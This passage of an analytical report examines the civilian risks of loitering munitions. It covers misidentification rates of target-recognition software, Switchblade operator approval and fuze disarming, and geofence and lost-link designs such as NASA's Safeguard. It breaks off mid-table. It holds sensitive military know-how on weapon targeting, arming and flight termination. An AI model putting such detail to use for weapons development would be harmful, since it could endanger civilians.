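The density η is the number of objects per square km that the software could mistake for targets, and *p* is the probability that it mistakes any one of them for a target. The expected number of false reports over a searched area *A* is α*A*, where α = η*p*. If the objects are randomly distributed, the probability of searching the whole area without a false report is e^(−α*A*).

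Suppose a munition flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 0.5 km wide, so it covers 50 square km an hour. If the area has two civilian vehicles per square km and the software misclassifies 1% of them as targets, α is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 false targets per square km.

| Search time | Area searched | Vehicles scanned | Expected misidentifications | Chance of a wrong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12.5 km² | 25 | 0.25 | 22% |
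| 1 hour | 50 km² | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 6 hours | 300 km² | 600 | 6 | 99.8% |

The six misidentifications in the last row are what the software would report if the munition kept flying and never struck, which Jacques calls a "non-commit mode". In real use the munition destroys itself in its first attack, so it can make at most one wrong attack. The last column gives the chance that this happens at some point in the search.

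The example also assumes that the strips never overlap and that the munition scans each vehicle once. It treats the vehicles as scattered at random and the error rate as the same for all of them, in any weather and from any angle. Finally, it assumes that no operator intervenes and that the munition meets no real target, since meeting one would end the search early.

That last assumption matters a good deal. In one case in Jacques's model for several targets, there is one real target per 10 square km and the weapon recognises 80% of them. Real targets then trigger attacks at a rate of 0.08 per square km, against 0.02 for false ones, so the chance of a wrong attack never exceeds 20%, however long the search lasts. With one real target per 100 square km, that chance rises towards 71% as the search continues. Long searches are therefore most dangerous where real targets are scarce, and a crew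 that launches without intelligence on the target's location may well be sending its weapon to such a place.

If no real target were present and the example's other figures stayed the same, the munition could search for only about three minutes before the chance of a wrong attack reached 5%. For a six-hour search under the same limit, the software could mistake no more than about one vehicle in 12,000 for a target.

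A manufacturer also cannot quote a single false target attack rate for a weapon, because η depends on where the weapon flies. Jacques contrasts a search for a Scud launcher in the desert with a search for a command van around a highway intersection, where the rate would be much higher. Tests can estimate *p*, but the user has to estimate η for the place and time of the search. Intelligence officers would provide part of that estimate, and at rush hour they could be wrong by a large factor.

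Mistaken attacks also matter to armies because a munition that hits a bus can't be used against a tank. Jacques reports that earlier analyses found the rate of such attacks to be the most critical factor in whether these weapons succeed. At the example's rate, a munition looking for one vehicle hidden in 50 square km has only a 63% chance of reaching it before attacking something else.

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, examined how a planner can limit wrong attacks. Lowering the software's threshold for declaring a target finds more real targets but also produces more mistakes. In one case, with a single real target and 25 false ones expected along the way, the threshold that maximises success gives a 54% chance of hitting the target and a 32% chance of hitting something else. If the planner caps the chance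 of a wrong attack at 20%, the chance of success falls only to 48%. A commander could order such a cap before launch.

They also let the threshold change during the flight. Without a cap on wrong attacks, the best strategy is to become steadily less selective, ending with a tactic they call "go for broke", because an unused munition is worth nothing. The gain over a fixed threshold is small, at most 3.4% in this case. But a designer who counts only hits would still have a reason to use a changing threshold, so anyone reviewing such a weapon should ask whether it has one.

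Requiring agreement between two munitions also reduces errors. Jacques considers a pair that attacks only if both classify the same object as a target. If each has a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, the pair's error rate is 1%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because if one seeker misclassifies a truck as a missile launcher, the other probably will too. In Jacques's example, with three types of vehicle that are not equally easy to confuse, the second munition repeats the first one's mistake 14.5% of the time, so the joint error rate is 1.45%.

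By the same reasoning, a human operator who catches nine in ten mistakes would cut the expected misidentifications in a six-hour search from 6 to 0.6. An operator who sees only the same ladar image that the software misidentified will catch fewer.

### Whether a radar is a safe enough target

Harpy looks much better than LOCAAS on this measure. Civilian vehicles are common, but very few civilian objects emit like an air-defence radar, so η is tiny. A radio seeker covers a wider strip than a ladar. If the strip were 40 km wide, 80 times the width in the example, Harpy would encounter as many confusing objects per kilometre flown as the example's munition if there were one such emitter for every 40 square km. The real density must be far lower in most places. Military radars are also military objectives by nature, so the seeker does not need to determine how they are being used.

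Atherton therefore sees limiting loitering munitions to their original role against air defences as one possible option. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that, for autonomous weapons in general, autonomy itself is a less urgent concern than the spread of modern AI into more settings than the older, more bounded systems worked in. Both positions are reasonable with respect to misidentification.

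But the false target attack rate counts only attacks on the wrong object. If Harpy hits a real radar parked beside an apartment block, the attack counts as a success in the formula. Suppose one emitting radar in ten has civilians close enough for the warhead to hurt them. One successful attack in ten then endangers civilians, even if the seeker never makes a mistake and α is zero. The attack may still be proportionate, but someone has to make that judgement, and the seeker detects only radio emissions, so it cannot detect the apartment block.

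A longer search makes the judgement harder. The crew may know every radar site in a small area and what stands around each one, but over hundreds of square kilometres it is guessing about most of them. The crew's knowledge also goes out of date, because many air-defence radars are mobile. A radar that stood in a field at launch can be next to a hospital by the time it switches on, and a defender may put it there deliberately. Atherton also cites a United Nations study that warns of spoofing, in which an enemy feeds a weapon false signals to steer it elsewhere. A cheap transmitter that imitates a radar could draw a Harpy to a target its crew would never have chosen.

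A long search is easier to defend in some places, such as an empty desert or a front line that civilians have left. The open sea also has few bystanders, but merchant ships carry navigation radars, so the seeker has to distinguish them from warships, and misidentification is again a problem.

Bode and Watts want states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and the radars Harpy usually attacks would meet that test. They also call for limits on duration and area, and for no autonomous use in populated areas. These further limits are justified even for Harpy. A munition that attacks only radars can reasonably be allowed to search for longer than one that attacks trucks, but not for nine hours over a region where people live, because nobody at the launch site can know who will be near the radar when it switches on.

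## Switchblade: arming, operator approval and calling off a strike

The person who launches a loitering munition can look at the target, and anyone near it, before the strike if the camera and data link are working. The American company AeroVironment designed its Switchblade family around this check. The US Army has bought the small version under the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System (LMAMS) programme, originally meant for killing snipers and people planting roadside bombs, according to Maneice (2016), in *Army develops critical components for Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System*. An operator approves each strike and can call it off seconds before impact. A munition that can be called off needs an unusual fuze, because its warhead has to become safe again in flight.

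### Range and the time left to decide

The small Switchblade 300 can carry either a fragmentation warhead for use against people or an armour-piercing warhead. The larger 600 is an anti-armour weapon. The weights, ranges and speeds below come from AeroVironment's datasheets, *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025) and *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025). The 300's endurance comes from the company's *Switchblade 300 Block 20* product page. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, assuming still air and loiter speed throughout.

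| Model | Weight in flight | Endurance | Range | Flight time to full range | Time left there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Block 20 | 1.7 kg | 20+ min | 30 km | 18 min | about 2 min |
| 600 Block 2 | 16.3 kg | 50+ min | 60 km | 32 min | about 18 min |
| 600 Block 2, with a second control station | 16.3 kg | 50+ min | 100 km | 53 min | almost none |

At full range, the operator of the smaller model has about two minutes to find a target, identify it and decide whether to strike, compared with about 14 minutes at 10 km. Flying to the target and loitering use the same battery, so an army that uses the advertised range gives up most of the loitering time.

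The 100 km figure depends on one operator handing control of the munition to another during flight. The second operator may then approve a strike on a target that the first one studied.

### From launch to the final dive

An Army notice to manufacturers, reprinted in SAM Daily (2013), lays out the intended sequence. Before launch, the operator, other observers or separate sensors positively identify the target. The operator enters the target's location in the control unit and launches the munition, which flies the assigned route by itself and can loiter on arrival. The operator then designates the target. During the final approach, either the munition tracks the target automatically or the operator steers the munition by hand.

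This sequence gives the operator two looks at the target, from two different sources. In a later notice quoted by Janes, the Army also wanted the operator to be able to pick out "targets of opportunity" by eye. Nobody has identified these targets before launch, so the operator has only the munition's camera to go on when approving the strike.

On current models, the operator commits the munition to an attack by tapping the target on a tablet. The 300 Block 20 offers three attack angles and a choice of where the warhead detonates. Its camera can pan from straight ahead to the left, so the munition can circle a target and turn in to attack without losing sight of it. According to European Security & Defence, this continuous view supports the wave-off by letting the operator abort or recommit against a moving target. The earlier 300 had separate front and side cameras, and the target could slip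 out of view during the turn.

GlobalSecurity.org's *Switchblade* reproduces the Army's technical requirements for LMAMS from January 2022. The operator must be able to wave off the munition and redirect it four seconds before impact, and the munition must then disarm automatically. (The copy has lost the mathematical sign in front of the four, but under either reading the Army does not insist on a wave-off any later than that.)

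### How the fuze keeps the warhead inert

A fuze's safe-and-arm device prevents an early explosion. In a mechanical device, a barrier separates a small, sensitive detonator from the main explosive until arming moves the barrier aside. An electronic device can omit the barrier because it uses a less sensitive explosive, which needs a sudden high-voltage pulse to set it off, and stops that voltage from building up before arming. Maneice reports that Army engineers developed a small electronic device for LMAMS, but AeroVironment's datasheets do not describe the Switchblade's fuze.

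The American design standard for fuzes is MIL-STD-1316, whose NATO counterpart is STANAG 4187. Janow (2012), who then chaired the Army's fuze safety board, set out the planned rules for electronic devices in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*. At least two safety features must control at least three switches in the path of the firing energy. At least one switch is static, meaning it closes and stays closed. At least one is dynamic and must keep opening and closing to charge the firing capacitor, so it passes no useful energy if it sticks in either position. At least two separate logic devices must control the switches, so that one faulty chip cannot close them all.

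The fuze may arm only after it senses the physical conditions of launch and flight. For a tube-launched aircraft, these might be the push out of the tube followed by sustained airspeed. If a soldier drops the munition on a rock, the jolt may resemble a launch, but no airspeed follows, so the second lock keeps the fuze from arming. An operator's order to arm can be required as well, but it cannot replace the physical conditions.

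*Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) quotes the definition of "armed" from MIL-STD-1316F, the current edition of the fuze safety standard. An electronic fuze counts as armed once the energy available to the initiator, the component that starts the explosion, reaches the maximum "no-fire" level. A mechanical fuze counts as armed once its barrier would fail to stop an explosion in 0.5% of cases. A fuze is therefore considered armed as soon as it is no longer reliably safe, which may be before it can reliably fire.

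Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, lists the maximum failure rates for launched munitions:

| Phase | Arms too early | Explodes too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Safe separation is the distance at which an explosion of the munition would pose an acceptable risk to the crew. If an army launches 10,000 munitions that only just meet the standard, about ten will arm after leaving the tube but before reaching that distance.

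Redington, an Army fuze engineer, multiplies failure rates to explain why two independent conditions are required. If each of two locks fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in a million. As with the backup mechanisms in mines, a shared fault removes much of this protection. If damp shorts out both locks in one munition out of 100,000, the combined rate rises to about 11 in a million, 11 times the pre-launch limit of one in a million.

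No army can test millions of fuzes to destruction, so engineers estimate these rates from diagrams of everything that could go wrong. Redington warns that the estimates are only as good as their assumptions. He also describes a shortcut in which analysts assume the software will fail every time, then check whether the hardware locks alone still meet the limit.

The rates protect the people who handle and launch the weapon. Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, the edition in force until 2017, the calculation covered the period up to safe separation or until friendly forces no longer needed protection. The standard set no corresponding limit for civilians under the rest of the flight path. This omission is easier to excuse for a shell, which spends seconds in the air, than for an aircraft that may circle a town for 20 minutes.

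### Getting back to a safe state

A Switchblade disarms automatically when the operator calls off a strike. Unlike an ordinary missile, which explodes soon after arming, it then keeps flying, possibly over friendly troops, and may crash before anyone finds another target. If the fuze stayed armed, a hard landing could set off the warhead. Automatic disarming also saves the operator from sending a second command while steering away from whatever made them abort.

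In an electronic fuze, disarming means opening the switches and draining the capacitor. If the capacitor starts at voltage *V*₀ and drains through a resistor with time constant τ, it falls to a safe voltage *V*ₛ after

*t* = τ ln(*V*₀/*V*ₛ)

Janow refers to a requirement that initiators of this type must not fire at 500 volts. With an illustrative starting charge of 1,500 volts and time constant of one second, the capacitor would take about 1.1 seconds to drain to that level. A slower drain would leave the warhead armed for longer over ground the operator had just decided not to attack.

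The fuze has to arm again before a second attack, but the push out of the launch tube happens only once. The designer must either store a record of the launch, which is a weaker safeguard than a fresh measurement, or find another condition for the fuze to sense.

Electronic fuzes also have an advantage after a crash. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* advertises that an electronic device without power is as safe as on the day it left the factory, and that such devices pose no unexploded ordnance problem. The first claim is plausible once the capacitor is empty, but the second is overstated because the explosive is still there. Charge can also remain after the power supply fails, which is why *MIL-STD-1316E* required fuzes to dissipate their firing energy within 30 minutes of a fault or the end of their arming life. According to Janow, the next edition was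 to replace the 30-minute limit with a time "as short as practical", which gives designers of short-lived munitions a reason to make dissipation faster but leaves inspectors without a specific limit to check.

Rules for recoverable weapons are still new. *L-297 Loitering Munitions* (Breiner and Ferran, 2024), a study for NATO's munitions safety centre, found that no existing safety programme suited loitering munitions well, partly because crews may retrieve and reuse them. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) lists new American guidelines, JOTP-057, for remotely controlled fuzes that are safe to recover from armed drones. A NATO counterpart, STANAG 4809, was due for ratification in September 2026.

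The safety boards are under pressure to work faster. A Pentagon memo of July 2025, which Ostar-Exel and Picinic quote, gives them 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. The boards don't have to approve a request in that time, but 30 days is a short time to find a fault shared by two locks that look independent.

### Ending a mission without a strike

If the operator finds nothing to attack, a munition with a nearly empty battery still has to come down somewhere.

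After a strike is called off, the Switchblade can explode in the air. The Army's 2022 requirements for LMAMS make this "command destruct" mandatory. It destroys the warhead and much of the electronics, but fragments and debris fall on whoever is below. Exploding higher up reduces the danger. If the fragments spread evenly in all directions, they are 25 times sparser 150 m from the explosion than 30 m from it, though any single fragment may still injure someone. The Switchblade 300's maximum height above ground is roughly 150 m, and 30 m is the radius within which the Army wants to limit collateral damage. The command also has to reach the munition, so if the mission ends because the link is lost, only an automatic trigger can detonate it.

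A crash with the warhead disabled avoids the explosion but leaves unexploded ordnance. A farmer who finds the wreck cannot tell whether the fuze disarmed, and a disposal team has to assume that it did not. *MIL-STD-1316E* called for features that help such teams make fuzes safe, even in fuzes that also had a self-destruct mechanism. The enemy may reach the wreck first and take the explosive, the radio and, in the 600 Block 2, a receiver for encrypted military GPS.

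Landing for recovery, if it works, saves the munition and leaves nothing behind, but it puts the crew at risk when they approach a recently armed warhead. The Army listed recovery and reuse only as a goal for LMAMS, and AeroVironment's two datasheets do not mention it. Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 can be recovered and reused. *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (Shephard, 2025) cites a company official who said that the operator can disarm the mechanical fuze during or after flight, that a visual indicator shows when it is safe to approach, and that the fuze complies with MIL-STD-1316. The crew must rely on both the fuze and the indicator, and the company gave no failure rate for either.

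Recovery would also reduce the munition's range. The Switchblade 300 flies about 34 km in twenty minutes at loiter speed, so if it had to return to its crew, it could go no further than 17 km out, with no time to loiter. Its return path might reveal the crew's position to an enemy.

While the link works, it is usually best to steer a munition that cannot land to empty ground and destroy it there. The LMAMS requirements make this possible if the operator starts while there is enough battery left for the detour. Over a town with no open ground in reach, crashing it with the warhead disabled may be less dangerous, provided someone collects the wreck, because the impact of a 1.7 kg aircraft does less harm than the warhead exploding.

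### What an approval is worth

The LMAMS requirements also allow a rough estimate of how long an operator has to call off a strike after recognising a bystander. In clear daylight, with the munition 100 m above the ground, the operator must be able to recognise people from 250 m away. At its dash speed of 161 km/h, or about 45 m a second, the Switchblade 300 covers that distance in 5.6 seconds. The requirements call for wave-off to be possible until four seconds before impact, when the munition is still about 180 m away. If a bystander becomes recognisable only at 250 m, the operator has 1.6 seconds, minus any video delay, to notice, decide and act.

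An attack at loiter speed would give the operator 4.9 seconds. At night, the minimum requirement is to recognise vehicles at 200 m, which leaves about half a second at dash speed. Recognising people at night is only a goal. The cameras on current models may exceed these minimum standards. If they met the Army's daytime goal of 500 m, the operator would have about seven seconds.

Recognising people is also easier than knowing who they are. The requirement does not cover whether the operator can tell a man with a rifle from a man with a shovel, which is the distinction the law depends on.

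The operator usually has some information about the target before the final seconds. They may have watched it for ten minutes, and a patrol may have identified it before launch. Approval can then be well informed, and the final seconds matter only if something changes. Approval is a much weaker safeguard for a target of opportunity at full range, when one person has one camera and two minutes of battery left. The wave-off is least effective when a child runs into the street at the last moment, which is the case people most often cite in its favour.

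Dividing the operator's attention would make this worse. The Army requires that a single soldier be able to operate the system. It also wants one control unit to be able to communicate with several munitions at once, though this is a goal rather than a minimum requirement. If two munitions dive within a few seconds of each other, one operator cannot properly check both before impact.

None of this gives an error rate. Bode and Watts report that gaps in public data fundamentally limit what outsiders can know about the quality of control over loitering munitions, and they urge states to publish details of operators' training. The closest operational evidence is still from 2003, when Patriot crews accepted their system's mistaken targets, but those crews were judging radar tracks rather than video. A useful trial would show operators recorded approaches, including some in which a civilian enters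 late, and count how many of those they called off in time. Armies could run this trial cheaply because AeroVironment already supplies a training simulator with the control unit.

### Adding automatic target recognition

AeroVironment has begun adding target recognition software to its anti-armour models. It advertises that the 600 Block 2 can "autonomously detect and classify" vehicles, aircraft and ships, both stationary and moving. Its 2025 datasheet for the 300 Block 20, the model with an anti-personnel warhead, lists no such function.

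The new Switchblade 400, a lighter anti-tank model, has the software too. The company's announcement, carried by Seapower, says the software provides "autonomous detection, classification, and elimination of threats". Army Recognition reports instead that it assists with classification and tracking, while the operator authorises the final attack and can wave it off. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army awards AeroVironment prototype OTA for Switchblade 400 under LASSO program* (2026) mentions detection, classification and recognition but not elimination.

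The Army's description supports the more modest version. It is considering the 400 for its Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance (LASSO) programme, which its budget documents describe as "semi-autonomous (human-in-the-loop)", according to DefenseScoop's *Army requesting more than $120M for LASSO kamikaze drones in fiscal 2025*. "Elimination" is therefore probably a marketing exaggeration. Still, a munition that can find, label and track a tank by itself may need little more than a software change to attack one without approval. The same documents list troops on foot among LASSO's targets, so it will matter whether AeroVironment extends the software from vehicles to people.

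The Army already buys weapons with recognition software. Defence Blog reported in *U.S. Army picks AV's Switchblade 400 for new strike drone program* (2026) that AeroVironment received a prototype agreement for the Switchblade 400 on 4 May 2026, shortly after a $186 million order for the Switchblade 600 Block 2 and the armour-piercing version of the Switchblade 300 Block 20. LASSO is meant for the Army's mobile brigade combat teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards deal to AV for new Switchblade 400 kamikaze drone* (2026).

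The software could improve approvals by finding targets sooner, which would leave the operator more battery time to study them, but it could also make approvals worse. It might label a vehicle as a tank at 500 m when the operator cannot make out the vehicle until 250 m. At dash speed, the operator would have to wait 5.6 seconds to check the label or commit without checking it. Crews under fire will be tempted to commit, a danger Bode and Watts see in human approval generally. They want states to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions altogether. That would remove the temptation, but it would also rule out software that only points the operator's camera at objects worth examining.

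Hardware locks keep the warhead safe even when software fails, so fuze engineers can assume that the software always fails. Target recognition has no equivalent lock. If the software labels a bus as a tank, only the operator can prevent the strike, and a poor image or a late commitment may leave less than two seconds to do so.

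## Geofences, timers and lost-link rules: Fire Scout and NASA's Safeguard

When the data link fails, what an aircraft does depends on its stored instructions and on whether its software carries them out. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost the link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing about 1,400 kg, during a test in southern Maryland. The helicopter should have returned to base by itself, but it flew into restricted airspace near Washington.

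### A return that never began

FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the link failed about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter flew 23 miles (37 km) the wrong way and was about 40 miles from Washington when the operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and brought it back. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman as saying contact was lost for about 20 minutes, while Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) says it was lost for more than half an hour.

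The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts and blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week's reporting, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and that the software then abandoned the routine. This explanation is second-hand but plausible. Test flights would easily miss such a fault because it appears only when the link fails and a command arrives at almost the same moment, so the fleet's roughly 1,000 earlier flight hours were weak evidence that the routine worked.

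The most common lost-link rule is to return to base, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2017), and it has failed on other drones besides the Fire Scout. In January 2017, an Army Shadow flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona and came down at Bergen Peak in Colorado, roughly 1,000 km away. The wreck had not burned, so the Shadow had apparently flown until its fuel ran out. The Register also describes a Reaper, a larger drone that can carry missiles, that did not follow its safety routine over Afghanistan. An American fighter shot it down before it reached the border. Neither aircraft had a working device that could end the flight once the main software had gone wrong.

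### A fence with its own computer

NASA's Safeguard is a small unit built to enforce a geofence on civilian drones even if the autopilot has failed. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues cite the Fire Scout flight as a well-known example of the danger.

Many commercial drones already have a geofence, but it usually runs on the autopilot's processor and relies on the same sensors, so a single hardware fault can disable both. *SAFEGUARD*, the 2016 design paper by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, therefore specifies a unit with its own processor, power supply, satellite-navigation receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. In flight, the unit takes no input from the aircraft's other systems.

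Before take-off, the operator loads:

- one polygon that the drone must stay inside, with a height limit;
- any number of polygons that it must stay out of;
- figures for how the aircraft moves, such as its mass, wing area, lift and drag;
- a flight plan, if the unit is also to check for departures from the route.

Nobody can send the Safeguard unit commands in flight, so a badly timed command cannot cancel its routine, as apparently happened on the Fire Scout. The same restriction would make a weapon less flexible. The operator of a Harop can move it to a different area in mid-flight, but with a Safeguard-type fence the operator would have to load both areas and the corridor between them as one polygon before launch. A remote override would restore that flexibility, but it would also make the unit vulnerable to mistaken or hostile commands.

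The design is also easier to check, because engineers can examine a few geometric functions far more thoroughly than a whole autopilot. A simple device they trust can therefore limit an untrusted autopilot. In a later paper, Dill and Hayhurst accept that a drone with high-grade sensors could run the same functions on its own computer, but warn that the loss of independence would reduce assurance somewhat.

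### Predicting a crossing

An aircraft keeps moving after its motors stop, so a fence that reacts only when the aircraft crosses it reacts too late. Safeguard therefore calculates ε, the greatest distance the aircraft could still travel if the unit ended the flight immediately, and places a terminate boundary that distance inside the permitted area's edge. The operator chooses a factor ρ greater than 1, and Safeguard places a warning boundary further in, at distance ρε from the edge.

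These inner boundaries move during the flight, because ε depends on speed and height. If a multirotor flying level at speed *v* and height *h* loses power and drag is ignored, it lands at a distance of

*v*√(2*h*/*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 m/s and 30 m, that is 12.4 m. Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, compared this formula with two real falls and found that each knot of wind carried the drones about 0.57 m further. For a 15-knot wind they needed about 8.6 m more, for a total of 21 m. Safeguard also allows for errors in position and for a sudden acceleration lasting 0.55 seconds.

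The unit uses two methods to check whether the aircraft is inside a boundary. Ray casting draws a line outwards from the aircraft and counts how many edges of the boundary polygon it crosses. An odd number means the aircraft is inside. The winding-number method counts how many times the boundary goes around the aircraft, and zero means it is outside. Using both guards against a mistake in either calculation, but both give the wrong answer if the position they are given is wrong.

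### Ending the flight

At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can turn the aircraft back. If the aircraft still reaches the terminate boundary, the unit treats this as a loss of control by the autopilot and signals a separate device to end the flight. Both outputs start in the "violation" state and change only when the unit has data showing that the aircraft is within its limits. This part of the design is fail-safe because a drone with no fence loaded cannot take off.

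In the version that Geuther and colleagues tested, the terminate signal fires a small explosive cutter that severs the motor's power wire. This last step is not fail-safe, because the cutter needs an electric current to fire. If its supply is dead, the aircraft keeps flying. Dill, Young and Hayhurst recommend a battery that lasts at least three times as long as the expected flight.

Cutting the power works for a multirotor because the aircraft drops, but most loitering munitions have wings and would glide. A munition that glides 10 m forward for every metre it descends would travel 1.5 km from a height of 150 m. For winged aircraft, the design paper suggests forcing the ailerons to opposite extremes and the rudder fully over, which brings the aircraft down quickly. The termination device then needs its own means of moving those surfaces so that it doesn't depend on the autopilot again.

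### What the tests cover

Geuther and colleagues flew Safeguard 48 times over a NASA test range, for a total of four hours. In eight flights, the unit triggered a lamp or a cutter on a dummy wire instead of cutting the drone's motor power. In two more, it cut the motor power.

For one of those two flights, the team had planned to fly a six-rotor Tarot X6 towards the boundary, but the drone surged upwards when the operator switched to automatic control. Its own fail-safe then created the danger by starting a landing without holding position, which let the wind carry the drone towards the edge of the permitted area. The safety pilot was trying to regain control when Safeguard, which shared no software with the drone, cut the power, and the drone fell inside the boundary.

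*SAFEGUARD*, a 2017 progress paper by Young, Dill and colleagues, reports a series of flights back and forth across a boundary with no false alarms and no missed detections. In another test, the team simulated an autopilot that ignored warnings and kept flying towards a forbidden area. Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone got there. The team often used a landing instead of a power cut to avoid damaging its aircraft.

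The engineers checked the software more thoroughly than the hardware. They developed it to NASA's standard for mission-critical software on uncrewed spacecraft, and in testing it correctly placed all of a million random points inside or outside the permitted regions. They also proved many of the core functions mathematically, though the proofs assume unlimited numerical precision, which no computer has. They ran another test on 500 polygons with 200 points each to check that rounding errors mattered only very close to an edge. They still lacked a complete proof of the ray-casting method.

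There is much less evidence for the whole system. Ten flights reached the point of termination, and even if all ten are counted as successes, they rule out only failure rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Safeguard cut power to two drones, both multirotors at low speed, and several parts of the 2016 hardware had no reliability estimates.

None of these papers reports a test on a munition, and there is no public evidence of a comparable unit on Harpy, LOCAAS or Switchblade. The closest equivalent, the flight termination device on the LOCAAS test vehicles, was only test equipment.

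Weight is one obstacle for small munitions. NASA's target weight for Safeguard was 8 ounces (227 g), and it limited the unit connecting Safeguard to the cutter to another 8 ounces. Together they could add as much as 27% to the weight of a 1.7 kg Switchblade 300, but less than 3% to that of the 16.3 kg Switchblade 600. A manufacturer could probably make a lighter device, particularly if it shared the fuze's power supply, but sharing parts would make the device less independent.

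### The margin a faster aircraft needs

Suppose a munition flies at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. The fence needs 10 seconds to detect an approaching violation and bring the aircraft down, and the measured position may be wrong by 15 m. The inner boundary must then lie

28 × 10 + 15 = 295 m

inside the edge of the permitted area. The 10 seconds have to include the fall itself. From 150 m, a fall takes about 5.5 seconds without drag, which leaves 4.5 seconds for detection and for moving the control surfaces. If the munition glides, 295 m is far too little.

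Margins on opposite sides add up to 590 m, so in a square 2 km across, the munition could use only a central square 1.41 km across, or about half the area. It could not fly at all in a square 500 m across. Confining a munition to a few streets therefore requires a slower aircraft or a quicker way to end the flight. If the warhead might explode on landing, the margin must also include the distance its fragments can travel.

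### When satellite positioning fails

The calculation assumes that the unit's position estimate is accurate to within 15 m. Buildings can block or reflect satellite signals, and an enemy can jam them or send false ones. The unit that Geuther and colleagues flew compared two sources of position and ended the flight if either failed or if they disagreed too much. Both sources were GPS, so the comparison can catch a broken receiver but not a false signal that shifts both positions equally.

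Ending the flight when GPS fails makes sense over an empty test range, but on a munition it would let the enemy easily bring the weapon down by jamming the signal, perhaps over a village. NASA's earlier prototypes used a network of ground transmitters as an independent second source of position data, but an army can't install those behind enemy lines.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so they can keep a geofence working through a short gap in GPS, but their errors grow too quickly for a long one. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position error is half of that times the square of the elapsed time, which comes to 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten.

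A timer can substitute for position data for a while after the munition loses GPS. If the munition is 3 km from the nearest edge at that point, it needs at least 97 seconds to reach the inner boundary at 28 m/s. The timer can therefore allow it 97 seconds to recover its position before ending the flight. The 28 m/s must be the highest possible speed over the ground, including a tailwind.

The timer needs its own clock, because GPS receivers get both position and time from the satellites, and an enemy who falsifies one can falsify the other. An inexpensive quartz clock is accurate enough, since an error of 50 parts per million adds up to less than a tenth of a second in half an hour.

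A mission timer, which starts at launch and ends the flight after a fixed period, also protects against failures that nobody foresaw. It would have ended the Shadow's flight long before it reached Colorado. However, a timer limits area only loosely, so it is a poor substitute for a geofence. It may also expire over houses, so the munition should head for a safer place while it still has the time and power to get there.

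### How long to wait for the link

A lost-link timer starts when the signal disappears. If its limit is too short, it destroys munitions whose link was about to return. Suppose that outages last 5 seconds on average, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that 20 occur in each flight. The probability that one outage lasts longer than a limit of *L* seconds is e^(−*L*/5). If the outages are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 does so is

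*P* = 1 − (1 − e^(−*L*/5))²⁰

| Limit | Outages that exceed it | Flights ended wrongly | Distance flown at 28 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 13.5% | 94.5% | 280 m |
| 15 seconds | 5.0% | 64% | 420 m |
| 30 seconds | 0.25% | 4.8% | 840 m |
| 38 seconds | 0.05% | 1.0% | 1,064 m |

No army would accept a weapon that lost 94.5% of its flights to a 10-second limit. The 30-second limit is workable, but it lets the munition fly 840 m unsupervised. That is nearly three times the 295 m margin, so a munition that loses its link near the edge still needs the geofence.

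Real outages do not always fit the exponential pattern. In the example, a five-minute outage is practically impossible, but Breaking Defense (2011) reported that a Navy admiral objected when a Pentagon tester counted a "five-minute data link drop out" in a five-hour Fire Scout mission as a failure. If one flight in 20 had an outage that long, any limit under five minutes would end at least 5% of flights. Enemy jamming makes long outages more likely. Designers need outage records from the terrain where the munition will fly, because an average does not show what share of outages are long.

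A two-stage rule avoids much of the problem. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, an undated set of instructions for the Shadow drone, describes one. After losing the link, the drone waits 15 seconds, then flies to a preset holding point and circles for up to an hour. If the link has not returned by then, the engine stops and a parachute opens. On the example's figures, 64% of flights would turn towards the holding point at least once, but most would regain the link within seconds and carry on. The reversible response can start early because a mistake does little harm, while the irreversible one can wait. A munition with 20 minutes of battery would need much shorter stages.

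### Choosing a lost-link rule

The right response also depends on what the aircraft is doing when the link fails. The MQ-9 Reaper's software continues a take-off without the pilot if the uplink fails above 50 knots, which is often safer than stopping. Air Force Special Operations Command describes one take-off in which the link failed while the aircraft was pulling to the left. The software followed its rule and continued the take-off, but with nobody correcting the pull, the Reaper ran off the runway, hit a sign and burned.

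Waiting is also dangerous if the link never comes back. Defense Daily's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* reports that a Predator, a type that carries weapons, disappeared in September 2017 after its crew failed to re-establish the satellite link.

For a loitering munition, the main options compare as follows.

| Lost-link rule | Advantage | Failure it invites |
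|---|---|---|
| Continue the whole mission | Jamming the link does not stop the attack | Nobody can cancel a strike on the wrong target |
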